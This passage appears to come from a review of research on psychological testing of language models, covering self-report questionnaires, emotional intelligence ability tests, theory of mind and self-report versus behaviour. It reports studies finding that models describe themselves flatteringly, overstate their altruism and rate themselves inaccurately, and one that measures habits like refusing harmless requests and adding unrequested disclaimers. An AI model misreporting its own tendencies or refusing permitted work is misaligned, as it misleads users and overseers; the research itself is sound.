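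The same bias may have affected the results of Serapio-García and colleagues. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated strongly, at 0.84, but its scores for different traits also correlated at about 0.56 on average, ignoring the sign. We would expect such correlations between different traits if much of the variation came from how favourably the model described each character, whatever the trait.

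Factor analysis can test whether a questionnaire measures the separate traits it is supposed to, by looking for groups of items on which respondents' scores rise and fall together. In human data on the Big Five, the items form roughly five groups, one for each trait. Sühr and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, did not find these groups in models' answers. Jung and colleagues describe the groups that did emerge as arbitrary, and report a second study with the same outcome.

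A high reliability score does not rule this out. The usual reliability statistics measure whether answers agree within groups of items chosen by the researcher. If a model gives flattering answers to every item, its answers will agree under almost any grouping.

Comparing a model with human norms requires a stronger property called measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for tests designed specifically for AI, gives the standard definition:

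F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the set of answers, ξ is the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure, g is the respondent's group, and F is the distribution of answers. The equation means that respondents with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever their group. For example, a person and a model that are equally empathic should be equally likely to mark 7. If training has taught the model to describe itself warmly, it will mark 7 more often than an equally empathic person. Its 6.8 and the human 4.9 are then not on the same scale, so the difference between them is meaningless.

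One weaker form of invariance requires each item to be related to the trait equally strongly in both groups, but one group can give higher answers on every item. Researchers could then compare the groups' correlations but not their averages. The failures of factor analysis suggest that current models do not meet even this weaker standard.

### Comparing questionnaires with replies to users

A questionnaire could still be useful without human norms if it correctly ranked a model's own tendencies. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The study used a long and a short questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, and another such pair on ten basic values such as benevolence, power and security. None of these questionnaires measures emotional intelligence,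 but benevolence and agreeableness are close to the qualities that matter in emotional support.

The comparison required replies whose connection to each trait was already known. Value Portrait, an existing dataset, has 104 real queries, some from conversations with chatbots and others from Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. Each query comes with five possible replies. Its developers had asked 681 people to rate how similar the replies were to their own thinking and to fill in the short questionnaires. The developers tagged a reply with a trait if people who scored higher on that trait tended to identify more with the reply (a correlation of at least 0.30).

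Song and colleagues then calculated how likely each model was to write each reply. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each, so a reply's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. To score agreeableness, the researchers averaged these sums over the agreeable replies to each query, then averaged the results across queries. Suppose one query has two agreeable replies with sums of −150 and −170, and another has one with −200. The first query averages −160, so the score is −180. Averaging in two steps gives each query equal weight, however many agreeable replies it has.

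These totals cannot be compared between models, so the researchers ranked the traits and values within each one. They then calculated how well the rankings from different methods agreed, averaged over the eight models:

| What was ranked | Long and short questionnaire | Long questionnaire and replies | Short questionnaire and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Five personality traits | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

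The questionnaires agreed with each other far better than they agreed with the replies. The figures for agreement with the replies are close to the correlation of 0.26 between self-reports and performance tests in people, but they describe how traits rank within a single model rather than differences between respondents.

Results vary widely between models. For personality, the agreement between a questionnaire and the replies ranged from 0.90 in Qwen 3 235B to −0.80 in Gemma 3 27B. With only five traits to rank, even 0.90 is not statistically significant by the usual two-sided test, so any one model's result is weak evidence. The evidence for the overall gap between the two kinds of agreement is much stronger (p < 0.001).

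Every extra token lowers a reply's total score, so a value can rank low simply because its replies are long. When Song and colleagues used the average per token instead, the agreement between value questionnaires and replies fell from about 0.3 to slightly below zero. The main finding still holds, but the exact figures depend on the scoring rule. Benevolence ranked first in the replies of seven models and second in the eighth, which is encouraging, but kind replies may have scored higher only because they were shorter.

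The models were also scoring replies they had not written. The researchers compared the five candidates for each query with ten replies the model generated itself. In four of the models, even the most probable candidate typically ranked between ninth and eleventh out of fifteen. The method therefore measures which prepared replies a model favours, and the replies it writes itself might show different tendencies.

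### Does the same mismatch appear in people?

Song and colleagues checked whether the low agreement could arise simply because questionnaires and replies measure different things. They split the people who had rated the Value Portrait replies into five groups, used four to work out which replies went with which traits, and tested the result on the fifth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. People in the test group identified more with the replies that matched their own questionnaire scores (p = 0.001).

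The connection exists in people, so it was reasonable to look for it in models. But the two results aren't fully comparable, because the participants judged whether a reply resembled their own thinking, which is another self-report, while the researchers measured how likely the models were to write it. Some of the connection in people may come from describing themselves consistently in both tasks.

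### Recognising what an item measures

A model with a stable disposition should respond similarly to different items meant to measure the same trait. On the long personality questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in the models' ratings, compared with 9% for random groupings. On the long values questionnaire, the figures were 53% and 23%. In the reply probabilities, the real groupings explained no more of the variation than random ones. Human ratings of the same replies did show some grouping by value, so the replies themselves don't account for its absence in the probabilities.

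Song and colleagues suspected that models were recognising what the questionnaire items measured. A statement about having "a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness, but a query about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend doesn't reveal which trait is being measured. The researchers showed models each item with the definition of a trait and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, a measure of accuracy that reaches 1 only if the model finds every correct match and makes no false ones. The average scores were between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies to such queries. The wording may have widened the gap slightly, because the researchers asked what the replies "primarily" measured, which is a stricter standard.

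To test whether recognition causes the consistency, the researchers rewrote all 84 items in the two long questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation explained by personality trait fell in all eight models, from 49% to 24% overall. For values, it fell only from 53% to 43%, which was not statistically significant.

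The personality result is strong evidence that obvious wording makes models look more consistent. The wording probably isn't the whole explanation, since the rewritten items are also narrower. Someone can be talkative without outlasting everybody else, so people might also answer the rewritten items less consistently.

Song and colleagues also compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the share of variation explained from 42% to 61% on the original values items but made no difference on the rewritten ones. Although four pairs are too few to settle the matter, the result casts doubt on the best evidence for the method, which is the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues found in tuned models. Instruction tuning may have made the models better at recognizing what a questionnaire is meant to measure, without giving them more stable personalities.

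Obvious wording may also explain why some questionnaires are misleading about harmful behaviour. Jung and colleagues found that models with *lower* scores on the sexism questionnaire tended to use more gender-stereotyped language in reference letters. They suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

### Playing a character on paper

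Persona prompts are a more direct test of whether changes in questionnaire scores carry over to replies. Song and colleagues told seven of the models to act as a man, a woman, a young or very old person, someone on the political left or right, or someone with or without a university education. They compared the resulting changes in values with the differences between these groups in the European Social Survey. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

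The similarity averaged 0.60 on the long questionnaire, 0.47 on the short one and −0.03 in the replies. For a persona aged 80 or over, it was 0.89 on the long questionnaire and 0.05 in the replies. The replies changed, but not in ways that resembled the people the models were asked to play.

The questionnaire changes were also more than three times as large as the real differences between human groups, relative to the spread of each profile. A model that plays a pensioner on a questionnaire therefore tends to exaggerate how pensioners differ from other people.

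The prompts that shaped both questionnaire scores and social media posts named the traits directly, which may explain why that finding seems to conflict with this one. A model told that it is 80 years old has to infer how an 80-year-old would reply, whereas an instruction to be extremely talkative specifies the behaviour. A developer who wants a warmer chatbot should probably ask for warmth directly and then check the replies.

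### What a rating tracks inside a model

Researchers can also compare a model's self-ratings with what is happening inside it. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) did this for momentary states such as happiness and interest in eight models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each held 100 conversations with another model playing the user. After every reply, the researchers asked the tested model to rate a state, such as how happy it was, from 0 to 9. They then removed the question so that it could not affect the rest of the conversation.

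Martorell and Bianchi compared the ratings with probes, which measure patterns in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. To build the happiness probe, they told the model to act happy or sad and found the difference between the resulting patterns. They built three more probes, for interest, focus and impulsivity. They then strengthened or weakened each pattern, and a separate model judged whether the replies had changed as expected. That model's judgments were correct 63% to 97% of the time, so the probes capture something that affects behaviour. Martorell and Bianchi take no position on whether this amounts to a feeling.

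The ratings had little connection with probe readings taken before the question. Even among cases with a significant positive link, the probe explained only 2% of the variation in ratings on average. Over ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus went up while the corresponding probe readings went down.

The link was stronger when the model began its answer, where the probe explained about 14% of the variation in the cases with a significant link. But by then the question about feelings had shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far, so the effect was not specific to questions about feelings.

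The ratings were also unspecific. A rating matched the probe for its own state better than the other three probes in only nine of the 32 combinations of model and state, and random matching would give eight. A model's rating of itself was linked to its rating of the user almost as strongly as to its rating of "the assistant".

Strengthening a pattern usually raised the matching rating, so the ratings carried some information. But a model's answer about how it feels is a poor measure of its state before the question. Larger models did no better, though all the models tested were far smaller than today's leading systems. These results don't apply directly to empathy inventories, which ask about lasting tendencies, but they make it harder to assume that a model answers such items by introspecting.

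### What a coherent profile is evidence of

A model can have a consistent profile simply because it has a consistent bias in how it answers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave questionnaires and behavioural tasks to 56 instruction-tuned models. They could predict a questionnaire's apparent reliability almost entirely from the share of its items on which the trait and the model's bias would lead to opposite answers.

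A model that agrees with every statement looks perfectly consistent if agreement always raises the score. If half the statements are reversed, so that agreement lowers the score, the model's scores contradict each other and reveal its bias toward agreeing.

Reversed statements give less protection on an empathy inventory, because the flattering answer is nearly always the empathic one. A model that describes itself favourably will agree that it understands other people and disagree that it finds their viewpoints hard to see. Both answers raise its score, and because they are consistent, the model will look reliable and pass the usual check for careless agreement.

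Other recent work reports that profiles are stable. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated testing yields information specific to each model, although models are harder to identify across languages than within one. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) describes coherent and fairly stable profiles but does not check them against behaviour outside the questionnaires. These findings are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues, because a habit of answering can also be stable and differ between models.

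A coherent profile therefore shows that a model can understand the items and describe itself consistently. A developer could give the same inventory to each new version of a chatbot to detect changes in how it describes itself. But a higher empathy score would not by itself be a reason to expect better replies to distressed users.

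## How models score on emotional intelligence tests with right answers

A model can raise its score on an empathy questionnaire by describing itself favorably, but this doesn't help on a test with an answer key. Language models began to outscore the average person on such tests in 2023, and by early 2025 they were well ahead on several that psychologists had written for people. What these scores mean is less clear, partly because who does well can depend on which answer key is used.

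### The first tests for models

*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for both people and models, the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU). It has 40 short stories, each followed by four emotions. The test-taker divides ten points among the emotions according to how strongly the character would feel them. The answer key is the average of 541 students' answers. The researchers converted the scores to an "EQ" with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as in an IQ test. GPT-4 scored 117, higher than 89% of the students.

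In the first story, a character's toy aeroplane falls from the sky a minute after take-off, and she finds a part that she could improve. On average, the students gave 3.56 points to "expectant", 3.09 to "excited", 1.78 to "joyful" and 1.57 to "frustrated". Suppose a researcher puts the story into a prompt and the model answers 4, 2, 1 and 3. Its score is the distance between its answer and the key, so lower is better:

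√(0.44² + 1.09² + 0.78² + 1.43²) ≈ 2.01

The students' distances averaged 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.82. A model that averaged 2.01 over all 40 stories would therefore have an EQ of 114.

If the test asked only for the strongest emotion, the model would be right, and so would one that answered 7, 1, 1 and 1. But under the SECEU's rule, an answer of 7, 1, 1 and 1 is 4.14 away from the key, equivalent to an EQ of 75. Someone who ignored the story and gave every emotion 2.5 points would be only 1.69 away, equivalent to an EQ of 120, which is higher than GPT-4's. On Wang and colleagues' other example, about a woman with cancer, an even split is closer still, at 1.12.

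The answer key is an average of hundreds of answers, so it has few extreme values and hedged answers tend to score well. Two items aren't enough to tell how an even split would score on the whole test. But hedging might explain why Babbage, an early OpenAI model with about 3 billion parameters, got an average EQ of 100 even though it didn't do badly on the same stories as students (a correlation of −0.12).

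EQ-Bench, which Samuel Paech released the same year, asked models to predict how intensely the characters in a dialogue would feel various emotions. Models' scores correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. We would expect a strong correlation when some models are better than others at almost everything, and ability EI is related to general intelligence in people too. Still, with a correlation of 0.97, little of the variation in EQ-Bench scores can be specific to emotion.

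In *EmoBench*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) rejected self-report as unsuitable for language models, but gave no evidence for this. They preferred ability tests because these measure understanding and performance, and they tried to write questions that a model could not answer by matching common patterns. Half of their 400 questions ask what someone feels and why, and the other half ask for the most effective action or reply. In one question, a teacher gives F as the highest mark because he thinks it stands for "Full". A student who gets an F should feel proud, but models tended to answer "disappointment".

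In English, GPT-4 got 60% of the questions about feelings right and 76% of those about what to do. The human average was higher on both, though only slightly on the second. On another test, the same model outscored 89% of people. The human averages here are rough because only 12 people took each half of this test in each language, and each answered 30 questions.

A few of EmoBench's own researchers set its answer key. For the questions about what to do, four of them divided points among the options and agreed closely (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one question, Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. The researchers preferred a gently humorous reply, while models tended to choose an apology and a promise to improve. The researchers are probably right about most friendships, but their agreement may partly reflect shared taste.

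### Six models on five published tests

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of models with people. It used five existing tests: the STEM and the STEU, which include the items about Lee and Eve; the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends); and two parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), which is about work.

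In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers gave these tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since superseded all six. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations. The human scores came from the original validation studies, which each had between 112 and 200 participants.

| Test | What the test-taker does | Basis of the key | Models | People |
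|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Picks the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | Expert opinion | 78% | 52% |
| STEU | Mostly names the emotion a situation would produce | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Names the two emotions in a longer story | Research on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| GECo Regulation | Picks the two thoughts she would have in a difficult moment | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
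| GECo Management | Picks what she would do about another person's emotion | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

Across the five tests, the models averaged 81% and the people 56%. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 did best, at 84%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst, at 76%. Every model's average was more than one human standard deviation above the human average. The significance tests overstated the certainty of the result by treating 60 runs from only six models as 60 separate respondents, but this hardly matters with differences that large.

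The comparison is less fair to people on the two GECo tests, where the models' lead was largest, at 30 points. Both tests ask what the test-taker would think or do. Someone who knows that dwelling on a grievance is unhelpful may still admit that she would do it, so her answer reflects typical performance more than maximal performance. On GECo Regulation, people averaged 56%, only slightly above the 50% expected from choosing two of the four thoughts at random. Many probably knew better ways to cope but reported their habits.

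A model cannot do well on GECo Management simply by being nice. In one item, a colleague who has lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The options include listening until he calms down, cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him, and telling him that the meeting is too important to miss. The answer key is based on a theory with five strategies, including avoiding a conflict and competing to win it. Each strategy is correct in 4 of the 20 items, so a model that always accommodated the other person would score 20%.

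### Tests that ChatGPT wrote

Schlegel and colleagues then asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests, including the answer keys. The model had just taken the originals, and the researchers had told it the correct answers to the items it missed. In five studies with 467 people in total, each participant took one original test and its new counterpart. For the STEM and STEU, they took short versions.

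People's scores on the original and new tests correlated at 0.46 on average. That is fairly high given that several of the tests had a reliability of only about 0.5. Two tests with that reliability would correlate at no more than about 0.5, even if they measured the same ability. The correlation was highest for GECo Regulation (0.74), whose two versions were more reliable, and lowest for GEMOK-Blends (0.27).

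The new tests were also about as difficult as the originals overall, with average scores of 63% and 62%, but some individual tests differed a lot. People got 93% on ChatGPT's version of the STEM, compared with 69% on the original, so it could hardly separate good test-takers from excellent ones. ChatGPT's version of GEMOK-Blends was much too hard, with people scoring 47%, compared with 68% on the original. On other measures, such as the range of situations and the correlation with another emotional intelligence test, the researchers could not show that the two sets were equivalent, though the differences were small.

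ChatGPT-4 evidently knew enough about emotions to write usable test items, which is harder than choosing among prepared options. Schlegel and colleagues recommend using it to write first drafts that people then test and prune. Their result doesn't show how well any model would do on unfamiliar items, because only people took the new tests.

### Could the models have memorised the answers?

The complete STEM and STEU are available online, so the models may well have been trained on them. If so, they could be recalling correct answers rather than working them out. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall items from four well-known questionnaires. The models could also apply the scoring schemes and adjust their answers to reach a target score. *GenPT* (2026) reports strong evidence that models which accept images were trained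 on the pictures from classic projective tests, in which people interpret an ambiguous scene. Neither study covers ability tests of emotional intelligence, but there is no obvious reason why models would not have been trained on those too.

The scores suggest that the models did not rely mainly on memorized answers. GECo Regulation is under copyright, and Schlegel and colleagues could print only summaries of most of its items. Yet the models averaged 86% on it, their highest result, compared with 78% on the freely available STEM and STEU. We would expect the reverse if they had relied mainly on memorized answers. This is only indirect evidence, since copyrighted material can end up in training data and random answers score higher on GECo Regulation than on the other tests.

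The test items ChatGPT wrote are also somewhat reassuring. Schlegel and colleagues had 434 people rate how similar each new scenario was to the originals, from 1 to 7. Only 12% of the new scenarios scored 5 or higher against any original, and most of those shared a topic rather than a plot. For instance, both versions of the STEM include someone who is afraid of flying.

New items written by people are a stricter check. EmoBench's items were new when GPT-4 took them, and GPT-4 did worse than people. But Sabour and colleagues also set out to make the items difficult, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to unfamiliarity and how much to difficulty.

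### When scores stop separating models

A test has a ceiling effect when so many respondents score near the top that it no longer shows who is better. The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale asks people to describe in their own words how they and another person would feel in a scene, so they can't recognise or guess the right option, but it still has a ceiling. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, a 2024 study, reported that ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97 out of a possible 100, so the scale did not separate the two models. The averages for French men and women were 56 and 59.

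Some answer keys on multiple-choice tests are wrong or debatable, so even a model with excellent judgement can score well below 100%. The six models that Schlegel and colleagues tested tended to get the same items right (agreement of 0.88). They may have missed the other items because they shared blind spots or because the keys were questionable. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so a newer model that gets 90% may not be more skilful than one that gets 84%.

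Benchmark developers have responded with harder tasks. The current version of EQ-Bench has dropped the answer key. Models take part in role-plays, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, compares their performances in pairs. This removes the ceiling on scores, since one model can always beat another, but the ranking depends on the judge.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) takes its answer key from the users themselves. Eleven adults had 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as money, politics and friends. They tagged their own emotions as they chatted and later marked which replies they preferred. The researchers then asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict those tags and preferences. Overall scores ranged only from 50.1 to 54.3 out of 100, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top and Grok 4 at the bottom.

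No model scored near the maximum, but some parts of the benchmark still failed to separate the models. When naming the user's emotions, ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and differences between models accounted for only 0.3% of the variation. They accounted for 20% when models predicted which of two replies the user had preferred. Opus 4.7 did best on this task, with 65% correct against 50% for guessing. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the replies slightly against users' preferences on average. Opus 4.7 came last at predicting users' yes-or-no answers about how they had wanted the chatbot to behave.

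Lubrano and colleagues conclude that these skills are largely independent. Opus models were the best at predicting preferences for seven of the eleven users, but with so few users, the exact rankings could easily change. Even so, a single emotional intelligence score looks like a poor summary of a 2026 model.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Schlegel and colleagues see a practical advantage in the models' scores. People often fall short of their best because they are tired or distracted, but the researchers write in their article on the study, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, that language models "can deliver optimal performance in every interaction". The models' test scores varied little between runs, but the researchers say it is unclear how well models handle real conversations.

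Work on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people, gives a more direct reason for doubt. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models and kept only those that three human checkers approved. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model answers three questions about each story:

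- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Because Mary can't see into the can, the correct answers are that she doesn't know, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
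| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% mean that the models were making a systematic error, not guessing. They judged Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. Models make the same mistake on an EmoBench question in which a mother finds her daughter crying after a job offer the mother hasn't heard about. They answer that the mother feels delight. This also matters for emotional support, because a chatbot that helps someone reply to an angry partner has to keep track of what the partner doesn't know.

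Newer models do not always do better. GPT-5 is the newest in the table, but the older o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on behaviour and judgement. More reasoning does not reliably raise scores either. Setting o1 to high effort raised its behaviour score only from 58.8% to 60.2%, and *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that pushing o3 and o4-mini to reason more made them worse at theory of mind tasks.

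Later models have made some progress. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tested whether models can link a character's actions to what the character knows. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, scored higher than the other models but lower than people. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may be smaller now.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations. Models may lack the ability, they may have it but not use it unprompted, or they may represent a belief internally without connecting it to their choice of action. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues reminded models of their own answer to the awareness question before asking the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour score rose from 67% to 97%, and its judgement score from 25% to 84%. The reminder contained only information the model had produced itself, so the model seems to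 have had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it. But even with the reminder, GPT-4o scored only 42% on judgement, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 26%.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried further remedies on three small open models. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour score from 29% to 63%. Showing it an answered question from a related story raised the score to 66%, but its judgement score fell from 26% to 14%. Gu and colleagues had reported a judgement score of 55% for the same model without help, more than twice the 26% found here. The scoring method may explain the difference, since Gu and colleagues had the model write out an answer, whereas Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to each option.

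*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) used a game in which two models had to settle on the same answer by working out what the other knew. This is closer to action than a test question about what Mary will do. The models credited their partners with knowledge the partners didn't have, and chose answers that made sense only from their own point of view. They played only with other models, so the game does not show how often they would make these mistakes with a person.

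## Emotional traits measured both ways in the same models

To learn whether self-reports and performance diverge in language models as they do in humans, researchers have to measure the same models both ways and compare the rankings. Few have done this for emotional traits. The most careful attempt compared models' self-ratings with the advice they gave, and the two often disagreed. Other researchers have given the same models a self-report inventory and an ability test, but tested too few models to estimate the correlation precisely.

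### From a statement to a request for advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, introduced a method called STAR (Situational Testing of Advisory Recommendations). They chose four of the 15 facets of trait EI: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Higher impulsiveness means lower trait EI. They collected 332 statements from public questionnaires on these traits and kept 260 after removing duplicates and filler.

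Many of the statements concern the respondent's own relationships and moods, so the researchers rewrote them as claims about the advice a model gives. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people who are upset with someone should try to put themselves in that person's shoes. The rewording also removes an ambiguity about whose shoes are meant. If a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, a model that puts itself in another's shoes might side with either the user or the friend. The researchers dropped some statements that could not become advice, such as "I can tell if people are lying", which left 155.

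One of the rewritten statements is "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." In the example the researchers showed their raters, a user has enough savings either to pay the maximum into a pension for the next few years or to spend a year travelling while still young. Paying into the pension fits the statement. Taking the year off goes against it and is the impulsive choice, because putting the present before the future is a mark of impulsiveness on these questionnaires.

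Google's Gemini 3 wrote 16 scenarios like this for each statement. Three people checked that each scenario posed a real dilemma and that the two actions pointed in opposite directions. If any of them objected, the scenario was removed, and 2,262 of the 2,480 remained. The checkers were evidently paying attention, because the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87% when the researchers secretly paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements.

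Ten more people then chose the action they thought preferable in each scenario. The 25 models were given the user's message and told to answer in at most two sentences, recommending exactly one of the two actions. Each model answered every scenario 20 times. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled which action each reply recommended, and its labels matched the researchers' own on all 100 replies they checked.

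The score for a scenario is the trait-positive rate:

trait-positive rate = replies recommending the action that shows the trait / replies recommending either action

If a model recommends the year off in 14 of its 20 replies, its trait-positive rate for impulsiveness is 70%. For people, the rate is the share of raters who preferred taking the year off, with a neutral vote counting as half a vote for each side.

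For the self-report, the models rated their agreement with the 155 advice statements from 1 to 7. Both measures therefore concern what the model recommends, which makes STAR a stricter test of self-knowledge than most. If a model were instead asked to rate how caring it is, and then gave cold advice, its rating might describe something other than its advice.

### What the models claimed and what they recommended

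Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the two measures only on scenarios where fewer than 70% of raters agreed, because a general tendency has sensible exceptions. A model may truthfully report that it recommends considering the other person's perspective, yet advise against it when that perspective is plainly harmful. If nearly everyone would make the same exception, the model's advice reflects the situation more than its own leanings.

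On these divided scenarios, the models' self-ratings poorly predicted the actions they recommended. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of 4 on impulsiveness, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Ranking the models by their self-ratings on a trait also often gave a different order from ranking them by their recommendations, so the model that claimed the most empathy was not reliably the one that recommended the most empathetic actions. When the researchers included the scenarios on which people agreed, the relationship between self-ratings and recommendations was even weaker.

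Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested whether each model gave more of the advice it endorsed most strongly. The results were inconsistent, and for several traits stronger agreement with a statement went with less of the matching advice. They sensibly treat these negative trends as a sign that there is no dependable relationship, rather than as a stable reversal. They present all of these comparisons as scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so there is no STAR figure to compare with the human correlation of 0.26.

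### How much of the mismatch is about self-knowledge

The impulsiveness result is weaker than it looks because the midpoints of the two measures don't mean the same thing. A model can consistently agree that people should think before they act and still recommend the bolder option in half of a set of close calls. Human raters chose the impulsive action about 42% of the time across all the scenarios, and the divided scenarios were by definition those where they chose it 30% to 70% of the time. Many of those raters would presumably have described themselves as fairly cautious. The failure to rank models correctly is better evidence because it doesn't depend on either midpoint.

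Even the ranking result may have an explanation unrelated to self-knowledge, because the models gave similar advice. Where people were evenly split, a single model's replies agreed with each other more than 91% of the time on average. When the researchers pooled one reply from each of ten models from different series, at least 83% of the replies typically favoured the same action. If most models lean the same way on most dilemmas, self-ratings have little difference between models to predict.

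The results also depend on the instruction to pick one action, since most models often hedged and offered both options without it. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe their prompt as a stand-in for a user who insists on a clear answer. Such users exist, but they are probably not the norm. STAR therefore measures which option a model picks when told to choose one, which may differ from its typical performance.

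Advising a user about other people is also a different behaviour from treating the user well. STAR would count a curt reply as empathetic if it told the user to apologise to her sister, even if it ignored how upset the user was. It might not count a warm reply that told her to wait a week.

The study also lacks a human comparison for its main claim. The raters voted on the scenarios but did not rate themselves on the statements, so we don't know whether people who call themselves cautious would choose the cautious action. Song, Choi and colleagues ran such a check and found a link in people. Without that check, a weak relationship in STAR could mean that models describe themselves badly or that the scenarios measure the traits poorly.

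STAR contains something close to a performance test. When at least eight of the ten raters agree, their vote can serve as an answer key, much like the majority key on the first tests of ability EI. Large models matched the vote in roughly 80% to 85% of cases when slightly fewer than nine in ten people agreed, while models with under 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance. In one scenario, a manager who is as afraid of layoffs as her team asks whether to admit it. Nine in ten raters would have her hide her anxiety, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting the fear because vulnerability builds trust. The majority may be wrong, which is the old objection to majority keys. Taubenfeld and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could compare these scores with the models' self-ratings, which would give a closer analogue of the human correlation than the one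 they report.

### Two studies with actual correlations

Two other studies of similar size did publish correlations between models' self-reports and their behavior, though not for emotional intelligence. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) asked 24 models to rate their own altruism on 15 items. The models then advised a friend in 17 dilemmas, such as whether to keep $100 or donate it all. Across models, self-rated altruism correlated with altruistic choices at 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.66. Andric warns that this doesn't show the two are unrelated, because the study could reliably detect only large correlations.

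Andric's main finding is that models overstate their altruism. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5% of the maximum, while they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. This comparison has the same flaw as the midpoint comparison in STAR. A rating of 5.65 out of 7 doesn't predict how often a model will choose to donate, so the 12-point gap has no clear meaning. Andric's pilot shows why both studies forced a choice, since every model picked a third, "balanced" option every time it was offered.

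Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to rule out the possibility that questionnaires written for people cover the wrong things for models. He wrote 300 items on habits that vary between chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The items fell into five groups based on the models' ratings, and he scored each model on all five. Human raters then judged a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests on the same traits.

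| Trait | Correlation between self-ratings and human ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 |

All five intervals include zero, and three also include 0.26. The average across the five traits is more precise, at 0.09 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. That looks lower than the human correlation, but the human figure is corrected for noise in both measures. The same kind of correction would raise the average of Contreras's five correlations to about 0.15 and the top of the interval to roughly 0.3. So even the most precise study of this kind doesn't show a clear difference between models and people, and the traits it measured are not emotional ones.

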